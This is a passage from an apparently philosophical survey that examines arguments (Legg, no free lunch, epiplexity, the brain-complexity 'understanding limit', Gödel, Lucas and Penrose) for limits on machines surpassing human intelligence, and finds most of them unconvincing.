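A defender of the law might accept all this and still argue that some abilities require complexity. Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that at least one does. His predictors are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time and data, and considered only sequences that some program can generate.

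For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts, so that the predictor is always wrong. This program is just the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits must therefore fail on some sequence whose complexity is also about 1,000 bits. More generally, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. Legg also showed that a complexity only slightly above this is enough.

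Together with the limit on closed programs, this does give a ceiling. A 1,000-bit program with no input and no randomness would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer will ever run, before it could turn into a predictor that learns every sequence up to 2,000 bits.

But the ceiling applies only to predictors that never fail on any sequence up to a given complexity. Legg proved that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating pattern, even one that repeats a billion random digits. To outperform people, a machine only has to be better at the tasks people care about. If people are computable predictors, each of them also fails on some sequence no more complex than a person. Legg's proof also doesn't rule out a simple maker producing a complex predictor, if the predictor can take in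 data.

Legg's result may matter more for where self-improvement can begin. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cites it and suggests that the simplest self-improving system might have to be as complex as its hardware or programming language, plus some model of its environment. Like von Neumann's threshold, this would be a minimum for the first machine and would leave open how far later ones could go.

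### Can ordinary computers build a more powerful class of machine?

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued in 2012 for a ceiling that depends on the type of machine instead of the length of its program. Turing had proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer, however much time and memory it has, can solve certain problems, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Mathematicians can describe hypothetical "super-Turing" machines that solve such problems. According to Bringsjord, an ordinary computer can never create a super-Turing machine, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++, Chalmers's term for a system far beyond the most intelligent human.

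Chalmers replied that intelligence does not depend on this classification. If people are no more than ordinary computers in the mathematical sense, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. This defeats the argument as a claim about intelligence. Likewise, the same laptop can run a program that plays chess badly and one that plays it better than anyone alive.

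Chalmers also questioned whether the barrier between the two classes would hold in practice. The mathematics covers only what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital input. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, a computer controlling robots might use those processes to build a super-Turing machine.

Bringsjord also argued that humans are already super-Turing and AI is not. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this about humans. If it were true, he added, some natural process would presumably give our brains this ability, and engineers might be able to use the same process in a machine.

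### The no free lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes, and may choose the second based on what he finds in the first. Whatever rule he follows, he will find at least one coin in exactly six of the eight arrangements, so a rule that does better than another in some arrangements must do worse in others.

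William Dembski and Robert Marks, who both support intelligent design, used this type of result to argue for a "conservation of information". Suppose a blind search has a probability *p* of finding its target and a better search has a probability *q*. They call log₂(*q*/*p*) the active information of the better search. If *p* is about one in a million and *q* is one half, the active information is about 19 bits. They argued that these bits must come from somewhere, because good searches are rare. If the average success rate of all possible searches is *p*, then at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them, or about one in 500,000 in this example, can succeed with probability *q* or more. Otherwise the average would be higher than *p*. So finding a good search by luck is nearly as hard as finding the target by luck, and Dembski and Marks concluded that evolution must have received its information from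 an intelligent source.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every possible problem or search is equally likely. Critics such as the mathematician Olle Häggström and the biologist Joe Felsenstein objected that nothing in nature supports this. If it were true of living things, changing one letter of a genome would on average do as much damage as replacing every letter at random. Many single changes do little or no harm. An organism that resembles a successful one therefore has a good chance of being successful too, and natural selection can exploit that.

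Even if every good search needs information from somewhere, the source does not have to be intelligent. Samuel's checkers program, for example, got its information from the rules of the game.

Sceptics have also used the theorem against the idea of a general superintelligence. They argue any change that makes a mind better at some problems must make it worse at others. Evolution has never produced an organism that is the fittest in every environment, and they expect that specialists would likewise always beat any single mind at some task.

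This argument has the same weakness. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than random guessing. If the theorem ruled out a machine generally more capable than people, it would also rule out people being generally more capable than random guessing, which they obviously are on the problems that actually arise. Real problems have regularities that a learner can use in many fields, since objects persist, causes repeat, and arithmetic is the same in physics as in accounting.

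The comparison with organisms has some merit, because real systems have limited resources. An animal cannot easily be both as light as a swallow and as strong as an elephant. But a computer can store many specialised programs and load whichever one it needs. This takes storage and time. The theorem covers only the number of possibilities a search tests, so it does not imply that the storage and time needed become too great at the human level.

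### What counts as new information?

Claude Shannon's information theory provides yet another possible law. Mutual information, written I(*X*;*W*), is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces one's uncertainty about *W*. According to the data processing inequality, if someone produces *Y* from *X* without consulting *W* again, then

I(*Y*;*W*) ≤ I(*X*;*W*)

Suppose a photograph of a coin is so blurred that heads and tails are equally likely. No software can determine from that photograph which side is up. It may produce a sharp picture of heads, but that picture is no evidence of how the coin landed.

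In the case of AI, *W* might be some fact about nature, *X* everything people have written about it, and *Y* a model trained on that writing. The model cannot contain more information about the fact than the writing did. For example, if nobody recorded how a die landed and the roll left no other trace, no system could work out the result, however intelligent it was. This limit no longer applies once the model makes its own observations, because it then has a source other than *X*.

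Even without new observations, the inequality does not prevent a machine from knowing more than any person, because nobody has read everything in *X* or worked out all that follows from it. The number 8,051, the product of the primes 83 and 97, shows how much difference this can make. Anyone who has the number already has the factors in Shannon's sense, because no other pair of primes has that product. The remaining uncertainty about the factors is zero bits, so factoring the number cannot reduce it.

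A person with a pencil, by contrast, does not know the factors of 8,051 at the start. The smaller factor cannot be more than the square root of 8,051, which is a little under 90, and there are 24 primes in that range. If she treats them all as equally likely, she has about 4.6 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 24). Trying the primes in order, she will succeed on the 23rd attempt and learn something new, although no information has reached her from outside. She can check the result with one multiplication. For a number with many hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets it find two large, well-chosen factors in a reasonable time, and some widely used codes depend on this.

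Shannon's measure does not capture this gain, because it is defined as if everyone who has the data already knows whatever the data imply. Turing criticized the same assumption when he answered the objection that machines never surprise us.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. To define it, they set a limit *T* on computing time and consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within that time. They then choose the program that makes the following sum as small as possible:

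length of *P* + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities, much like the penalty used in pretraining. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with that much computing time can extract. The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much of the data still looks random to the learner.

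A list of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity but high entropy, because no program predicts the tosses better than a short one that gives each result a probability of one half. An alternating list of 0s and 1s has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program improves predictions enough to justify its length.

Finzi and colleagues use the measure to resolve three apparent paradoxes. The first is that, by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, a fixed procedure cannot add more than a trivial amount of information to its input, yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and AlphaZero, a later game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned strategy from the rules of its games. The second is that the total information in data should not depend on the order in which they arrive, yet someone who reads 83, 97 and then 8,051 can predict the last number by multiplying,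 while someone who reads 8,051 first has to factor it to predict the other two. The third is that a model that fits its data perfectly should learn only the process that produced them, yet it may have to learn much more. For example, a mystery writer can choose the murderer before writing a word, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

The researchers used cellular automata to test whether a simple procedure can create something to learn. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, that changed in steps. A fixed rule set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule takes only eight bits to specify. The researchers started with random rows, ran each rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They did this for three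 rules, using 100 million tokens of data.

With rule 15, the models soon learned to predict the result almost perfectly, and there was little more to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, because the output looked random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so no one could have predicted this difference from Kolmogorov complexity.

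In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that had to predict the final row directly with models that could write out the intermediate rows. The direct predictors had too little computing power to follow every step, so they had to find shortcuts, probably by learning how patterns moving across the row behave when they collide. Their epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models became the better choice, probably because they had found the short original rule, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. The extra structure was useful only to a learner that lacked the computing power for the full calculation. In both experiments, the researchers estimated epiplexity from the training of neural networks, since nobody can search through all possible programs.

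They have proved something more limited. Assuming that secure random-number generators exist, they show that a fixed program can turn a short random seed into a much longer output that looks almost completely random to any observer with realistic computing power. This contradicts the supposed law for such an observer, but the program creates only apparent randomness, which nobody can learn from. For structure, they think there is probably no fixed limit on how far a program's output can exceed the program in epiplexity, but they have not proved it. They also note that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for any particular task.

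## Must people understand the brain before they can build something smarter?

Even if no mathematical law stops a simple maker from producing a more capable machine, people might never find out how to make one. The understanding limit rests on the idea that the brain is too complicated for a brain to understand. As an argument in steps:

1. To build a machine smarter than the human brain, people must first understand how the brain produces intelligence.
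2. No mind can fully understand something as complex as itself.
3. The human brain is as complex as the mind that would have to understand it.
4. Therefore, people cannot build a machine smarter than the human brain.

Anyone who thinks the mind is what the brain does will find the third premise hard to deny. The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in the first two premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both true.

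If understanding the brain means knowing every detail, down to each connection between nerve cells, then the premise that people cannot understand it looks plausible, because a brain that stored all this about itself would have little room for anything else. But the premise that people must understand the brain before they can build something smarter then looks false, since engineers seldom know their own products so well. No single person knows what every transistor in a modern processor does, yet teams whose members each know a part can build one. If understanding the brain instead means knowing the principles on which it works, the premise that people must understand it first is more plausible. But the premise that they cannot understand it then loses its support, because principles can be far simpler than the things they explain. A physicist can explain why heated air presses harder on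 its container without following a single molecule.

### Pugh's saying

A popular saying makes the second premise sound obvious. It holds that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* attributes it to the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, around 1938. The evidence is a footnote by his son, George Edgin Pugh, who put the saying at the head of a chapter in his 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Nobody seems to have found it in print before then, so the earlier date depends on the son's word. Others have been credited too. Wikiquote's *Emerson Pugh* lists the saying under Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who would have been about nine in 1938.

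The saying is true only if a brain's power to understand always falls short of its own complexity. This is surely the case for worms, but nobody has shown that it must remain so as brains become more complex. The power to understand might grow faster than complexity and eventually overtake it. That power also depends on more than the brain. People today have much the same brains as people did 10,000 years ago, but they understand far more because they have writing, mathematics and computers, and because thousands of them can divide a subject among themselves.

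### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more careful argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence starts to grow far beyond ours, would arrive around 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that this would require much smarter software as well as faster hardware, and that people would need a scientific understanding of human cognition before they could write that software.

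They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in AI researcher Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), they say that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain was their main example. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons.

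The complexity brake would slow progress without necessarily stopping it, and Allen and Greaves were arguing about when the singularity would arrive. Their argument also left open routes other than understanding the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake applies mainly to the first.

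Kurzweil replied about a week later, in a piece reposted as *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and had cited only an essay from 2001. His best-known argument about the brain's complexity is that the genome contains the brain's design, so the design cannot hold more information than the genome does. The genome holds at most six billion bits, which is less than many computer games take up. This limits how much engineers would have to copy, but it doesn't show that they would understand the result. Even a very short description can have consequences that are hard to predict, as cellular automata with eight-bit rules show.

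Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people don't need to understand the brain to build something smarter, because they can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This is right in principle, but whoever builds the scanner has to know which features of the brain to record. If the scan misses a chemical signal that neurons depend on, the simulation may not work, and nobody will know why. Even a perfect copy would surpass the original only by running faster or in greater numbers.

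### Are people clever enough to start?

Walsh wrote that intelligence covers a wide spectrum, from cockroaches through mice to humans, and that there is no reason to suppose the human level is a tipping point after which improvement speeds up. Some people say it is one because humans are the only animals that can design new intelligence. Walsh replied that they are assuming what they need to prove, that people are clever enough to design a machine clever enough to start improving rapidly. People may fall short of something like von Neumann's threshold.

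Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though people sometimes cite him as if he thought that machines could not surpass us. He doubted only that such a machine would set off a runaway process, and thought that we might have to program much of its intelligence "painfully ourselves".

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments against a runaway "far from conclusive", but on this point he needed only to show that his opponents had not proved their case. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered him point by point and cited Chalmers's argument that a series of AIs, each able to build a slightly better one, would lead to superintelligence. That argument starts with an AI that can already build a better one, so it does not establish whether people can build the first in the series.

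### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Most of these writers argue about how soon people will build such a machine. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that nobody will ever build a machine that even matches human general intelligence. Their reasoning also covers machines that learn, so a defender of the understanding limit could use it against anyone who hopes to replace understanding with training.

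Landgrebe and Smith argue that no amount of computing will reproduce what a system does if people cannot obtain an adequate mathematical model of it, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement such models. They hold that a human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system in a technical sense. Such a system evolves, depends on context and exchanges energy with its surroundings, and the set of states it can be in does not stay fixed. They think mathematics can capture these systems only partly and for limited purposes.

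The formal part of their argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But one win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible gamblers is more than 130 times the starting sum, while a typical gambler has about half a percent of it left.

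A low error rate on past examples guarantees a low error rate on later ones only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution always changes and the guarantee never holds.

Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the mind is more than physical, and they accept that a computer could simulate a complex system given its equations and starting state. But they deny that anyone could ever obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Some of their opponents appeal to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They answer, correctly, that the theorem does not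 show that training will find the right network. They add that it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that intelligence is one.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows that non-ergodicity is not enough to prevent modelling, because a few lines of code can model Peters's gamble exactly. They accept that real complex systems are different, but the difference must then come from something other than the two averages disagreeing. The lack of a guarantee is also too weak an obstacle for their argument, because people learn from the past too, and nothing guarantees that they will cope with the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. If the brain is a physical system shaped by evolution and experience, then some physical systems with only a past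 to learn from can handle new situations. A machine would not need a model of every particle in a brain to do the same.

They predict that machines will fail on text sequences that are not in their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message to a chatbot is a new sequence. They may mean situations unlike anything in the training material, which would be a more serious test.

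Landgrebe and Smith also question the test results that people cite as evidence of general ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the solutions were in their training data. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to limit such leaks, was launched, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older set. Later models have scored higher. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the harder problems explain part of the gap, and that a faulty test cannot prove the ability is missing.

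### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a program with human abilities is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

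They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has access to perfect data from a distribution *D*. Each sample consists of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the greatest length of a situation. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm *A*, with a program no longer than a fixed limit *K*, such that

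Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set that people might show in situation *s*. If there are 100 possible behaviours and five of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm only has to beat this by a small margin, ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and her colleagues deliberately made the task this easy. They reason that if even this is too hard, building human-like AI from messy real-world data must be harder.

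They claim that the task is *intractable*, meaning that the resources it takes become astronomical as situations approach realistic complexity. More exactly, they claim it is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large family of other problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Given strings that are each labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling these cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different.

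Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
2. Test the algorithm it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the algorithm that does best.
4. If this algorithm clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it does not, answer that none does.

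All of this would be fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method cannot exist. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They consider today's systems "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

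Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in the first of the four steps. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings from any source that a fast program can sample. If it did have to work on every such source, the theorem would show only that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known for decades. That result leaves open whether human behaviour can be learned.

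Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used for testing image recognition, though programs have been doing this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning a trivial task, such as telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

Real photographs are learnable because they have structure. Human behaviour also has structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules. A learning method can have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer certain kinds of pattern, which helps if the data contain those patterns. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits natural images. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to describe the distribution of that behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive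 bias suits it.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary source. People can carry out algorithms, and a learner could not work out some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They can do more with pen and paper, but the learning may become easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, prediction may be impossible, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that.

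He claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human behaviour in general, not that they can. Van Rooij's group does not seem to have published a reply. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest published an article on the dangers of combining psychology with AI (listed in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*). In it, they still call AI systems decoys and cite the 2024 paper in support.

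Even a repaired proof would not limit how well machines can perform, because Dr. Ingenia's task is to imitate people. A machine could be far better than people at many tasks while behaving very little like them. For example, a program that beats every human at chess makes moves that no human would make. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" systems as if the two were the same.

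### Building without understanding

Evolution is a counterexample to the first premise, that people must understand the brain before they can build something smarter. It produced human brains from ancestors that had no brains, without understanding anything. Random changes in genes altered how nervous systems grew, and animals with useful changes left more offspring. Understanding is therefore not necessary to make a human-level intelligence out of ordinary matter.

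Children provide similar evidence about the intractability theorem, because they learn to behave like people within a couple of decades from data much worse than Dr. Ingenia's. This does not directly refute the theorem, which allows that a suitable algorithm exists and concerns only how hard it is to find. Evolution may have done most of that search before the child was born. But children do show that a learner with the right inductive bias can learn human behaviour, and that evolution, a blind process, was able to supply that bias.

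A defender of the understanding limit may reply that people do not have the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took. Aircraft are a better comparison in this respect. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before physicists had a satisfactory theory of how wings produce lift and without knowing how a bird's brain controls its muscles. Airliners now fly faster and carry more than any bird. The Wrights did not need to explain how birds fly, but they did need knowledge about flying, much of which they got by testing. They had tested many small wings in a wind tunnel and worked out how a pilot could keep an aircraft balanced.

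Language models fit the first premise even less well. Their developers can read every parameter set in training, but they cannot say what procedure those parameters carry out for most of what a model does. Nobody had to explain how the brain understands a sentence before these models could answer questions, translate and write working software. If the first premise were true of mental abilities in general, developers could not have built language models this way.

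These models do not yet refute the understanding limit, because none is smarter than people in every area. Their developers also had a resource that evolution lacked, an enormous body of text produced by human brains. Someone could therefore argue that training can substitute for understanding the brain only up to the level of the people who wrote the text. That is the source limit, and it would need its own defence, because it does not depend on how well anyone understands the brain.

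### What trial and error costs

Evolution shows that a search without understanding can succeed, but not that people could muster enough computing power to run one. As a rough illustration, suppose that a billion animals with nervous systems were alive at any time over the past 600 million years, and that each lived for a year. That makes 6 × 10¹⁷ lives. A computer would need about 19 billion years to simulate them all at one life per second, and a million such computers would need 19,000 years. The true number of animals was much larger, since insects alone number far more than a billion.

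Engineers can search more efficiently than evolution does. Evolution depends on random changes that happen to help, while pretraining calculates a useful direction of change for every parameter at once. Someone who tested a billion parameters one at a time would need a billion tests to learn as much. People can also divide a problem into parts, as Ashby proposed, and keep what they learn from each attempt. But none of this shows how much computing power it would take to build something smarter than people. The search could need little, or more than anyone can afford, and partial understanding of the brain might make the difference.

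The reliable test that Ashby's searching machine needs can also be slow. An economic policy might take thirty years to show its effects. If nobody understands the economy well enough to judge the policy sooner or to build a good model, each trial takes thirty years, however fast the machine generates new policies.

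## Do Gödel's theorem or the nature of the mind rule out superior machines?

Trial and error can only find abilities that a machine can have, and some philosophers argue that the human mind does something no computer could. The most precise argument for this starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed list of starting statements, or axioms, together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a program to check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic has some statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.

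Gödel's proof encodes statements as numbers. Suppose the symbols 0 and = have the codes 1 and 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 into primes recovers the formula. The same method turns a whole proof into a single number, so claims about what the system can prove become claims about numbers, which the system can express.

Gödel used this code to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "This system cannot prove G." If the system proved G, it could also confirm by calculation that a proof of G exists. That would contradict G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

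A second theorem follows from the first, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough for the system to carry out, so it can prove "If this system is consistent, then G." If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible.

### Turing's mathematical objection

In his 1950 paper, Turing discussed the "mathematical objection" that results like Gödel's prove machines have a limitation that people don't. He preferred to use his own 1936 theorem because it is directly about machines. Suppose a machine with unlimited memory and time is given a description of a second machine and asked whether that second machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the description is related to the first machine in a certain way, the first machine must either answer wrongly or never answer. A person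 is in a similar position when asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?"

Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines. He admitted that people feel superior when they catch a machine out, but he gave this feeling little weight because people often give wrong answers too. He added that people can catch out only one machine at a time, so even if someone is cleverer than a given machine, another machine might be cleverer still.

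### Gödel's disjunction

Sieg notes that Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians. But in a 1951 lecture, quoted by Barcsák (2025) in *The Ethics of Logic*, Gödel claimed to have established only the weaker result that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could ever settle them.

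Koellner (2018) sets out the argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let *K* be everything that an idealised human mind could prove, and assume that everything in *K* is true. Suppose that some machine can produce exactly the statements in *K*. Truths cannot contradict one another, so the machine's formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem there is a true statement G that the machine cannot produce. G is therefore not in *K*. The negation of G is false, so it isn't in *K* either, and no human could ever prove or disprove G. So either no machine matches *K*, or there are truths of arithmetic that humans can never prove.

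Koellner shows that this reasoning is rigorous within a suitable formal framework. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, but he thought that a proof would first require resolving the paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that can apply to themselves. If he was wrong, the other alternative holds, and an idealised mathematician and some machine could be exactly equal.

### Lucas's argument

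The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove what Gödel only believed. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that reproduced a human mind would have to be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a statement G that this machine cannot produce as true.
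4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the machine does not reproduce the person's mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have its own unprovable statement. Even if the engineer programmed the machine to keep adding such statements forever, the program would still be a finite rule, so Gödel's theorem would apply to the enlarged system too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

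I. J. Good objected that Lucas would have to prove that he can always find the flaw, and that an engineer could use such a proof to design a machine that always finds it too. Lucas answered that people can get the hang of a style of argument without having a complete set of rules for it. That may be true, but Lucas assumed that getting the hang of something is not itself a computation, which is what he was trying to show.

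### Can a person know that the machine is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already attacked an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. They may have good reasons to think so when the system is a short list of axioms, but hardly when it is complicated enough to describe a human mind.

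Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a talk he first gave in 1990, replied that he can ask whoever proposed the machine whether it is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including 0 = 1, so an inconsistent machine would not be a serious candidate. If the proposer vouches for the machine's consistency, Lucas can conclude that G is true. He can also ask whether the machine would ever prove G, and a proposer who doesn't know should find out. If the machine would prove G, it is inconsistent; if not, there is something it cannot prove, so it must be consistent.

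But Turing's theorem implies that no general method can determine whether a machine will ever produce a given statement, so an honest proposer might never be able to answer. A person who takes the proposer's word also gets information that the machine was not given. If someone told the machine that its original axioms were consistent, it could derive G just as easily. Lucas would then call it a different machine, but the person has also learned something new.

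Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine without knowing which one. Such a person could not construct their own G, because that requires knowing the machine's exact rules. Lucas replied that claiming the mind is some machine is empty unless the machine is specified. But the claim can be true even if nobody can specify the machine, just as a woman has a definite number of hairs on her head even if nobody counts them. The logician Timothy Carlson later proved that an idealised reasoner can consistently know that it is a machine, provided it does not know which one.

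### Mistakes and idealised minds

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy. When they notice a contradiction, they withdraw one of the statements, and unlike an inconsistent system, they do not assert just anything. He thought a machine that corrected its mistakes this way would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

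His footnote gives a reason for doubt. Gödel's method works if some program could list every statement that the machine accepts. A machine that revises its opinions may not meet this condition, because its output includes statements it will later withdraw, and there may be no program to pick out the ones it will keep. Turing had said in 1947 that theorems of this kind do not show how intelligent a machine can be if it does not claim to be infallible. A language model follows exact rules when it calculates probabilities, but the sentences it writes are not the theorems of a consistent system. Nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents it from writing, correctly, that some system's G is true.

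Lucas's argument also compares the machine with an idealised mind that never dies. A real mathematician who wrote down one statement a minute for 60 years, without sleeping, would produce about 32 million, and a machine could print the same list. Lucas accepted this but answered that what matters is what a living person could still go on to do. It is hard to say exactly what that includes, though it may cover proofs too long to write down in the lifetime of the universe, or axioms nobody has thought of yet.

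Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate, and compares entering it to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally from an implausible beginning. He accepts the terms for the sake of argument and still finds that Lucas's proof fails. The principles Koellner uses seem to cover everything that supporters of the early arguments assumed, and other logicians had shown that nobody can use them to prove that the mind is not a machine. Solomon Feferman objected that the argument rests on a confusion between which theorems people can prove and how they find the proofs. People might prove exactly the theorems of some formal system without thinking at all like a machine that lists them.

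Most logicians who have examined Lucas's argument reject it. Lucas took comfort in his critics' disagreement about where he went wrong, but an argument can have more than one faulty step. According to *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski followed leading logicians, including Gödel himself, in refuting Lucas's argument.

### What Penrose added

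The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* and asked what in the brain could allow people to do more than compute. As far as anyone knows, a computer could in principle simulate the known laws of physics to any accuracy. Penrose therefore proposed that conscious understanding depends on an undiscovered theory linking quantum mechanics with gravity. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he suggested that the relevant processes take place in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the necessary quantum states would last no more than about a ten-trillionth of a second in the brain, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of the theory disputed his assumptions.

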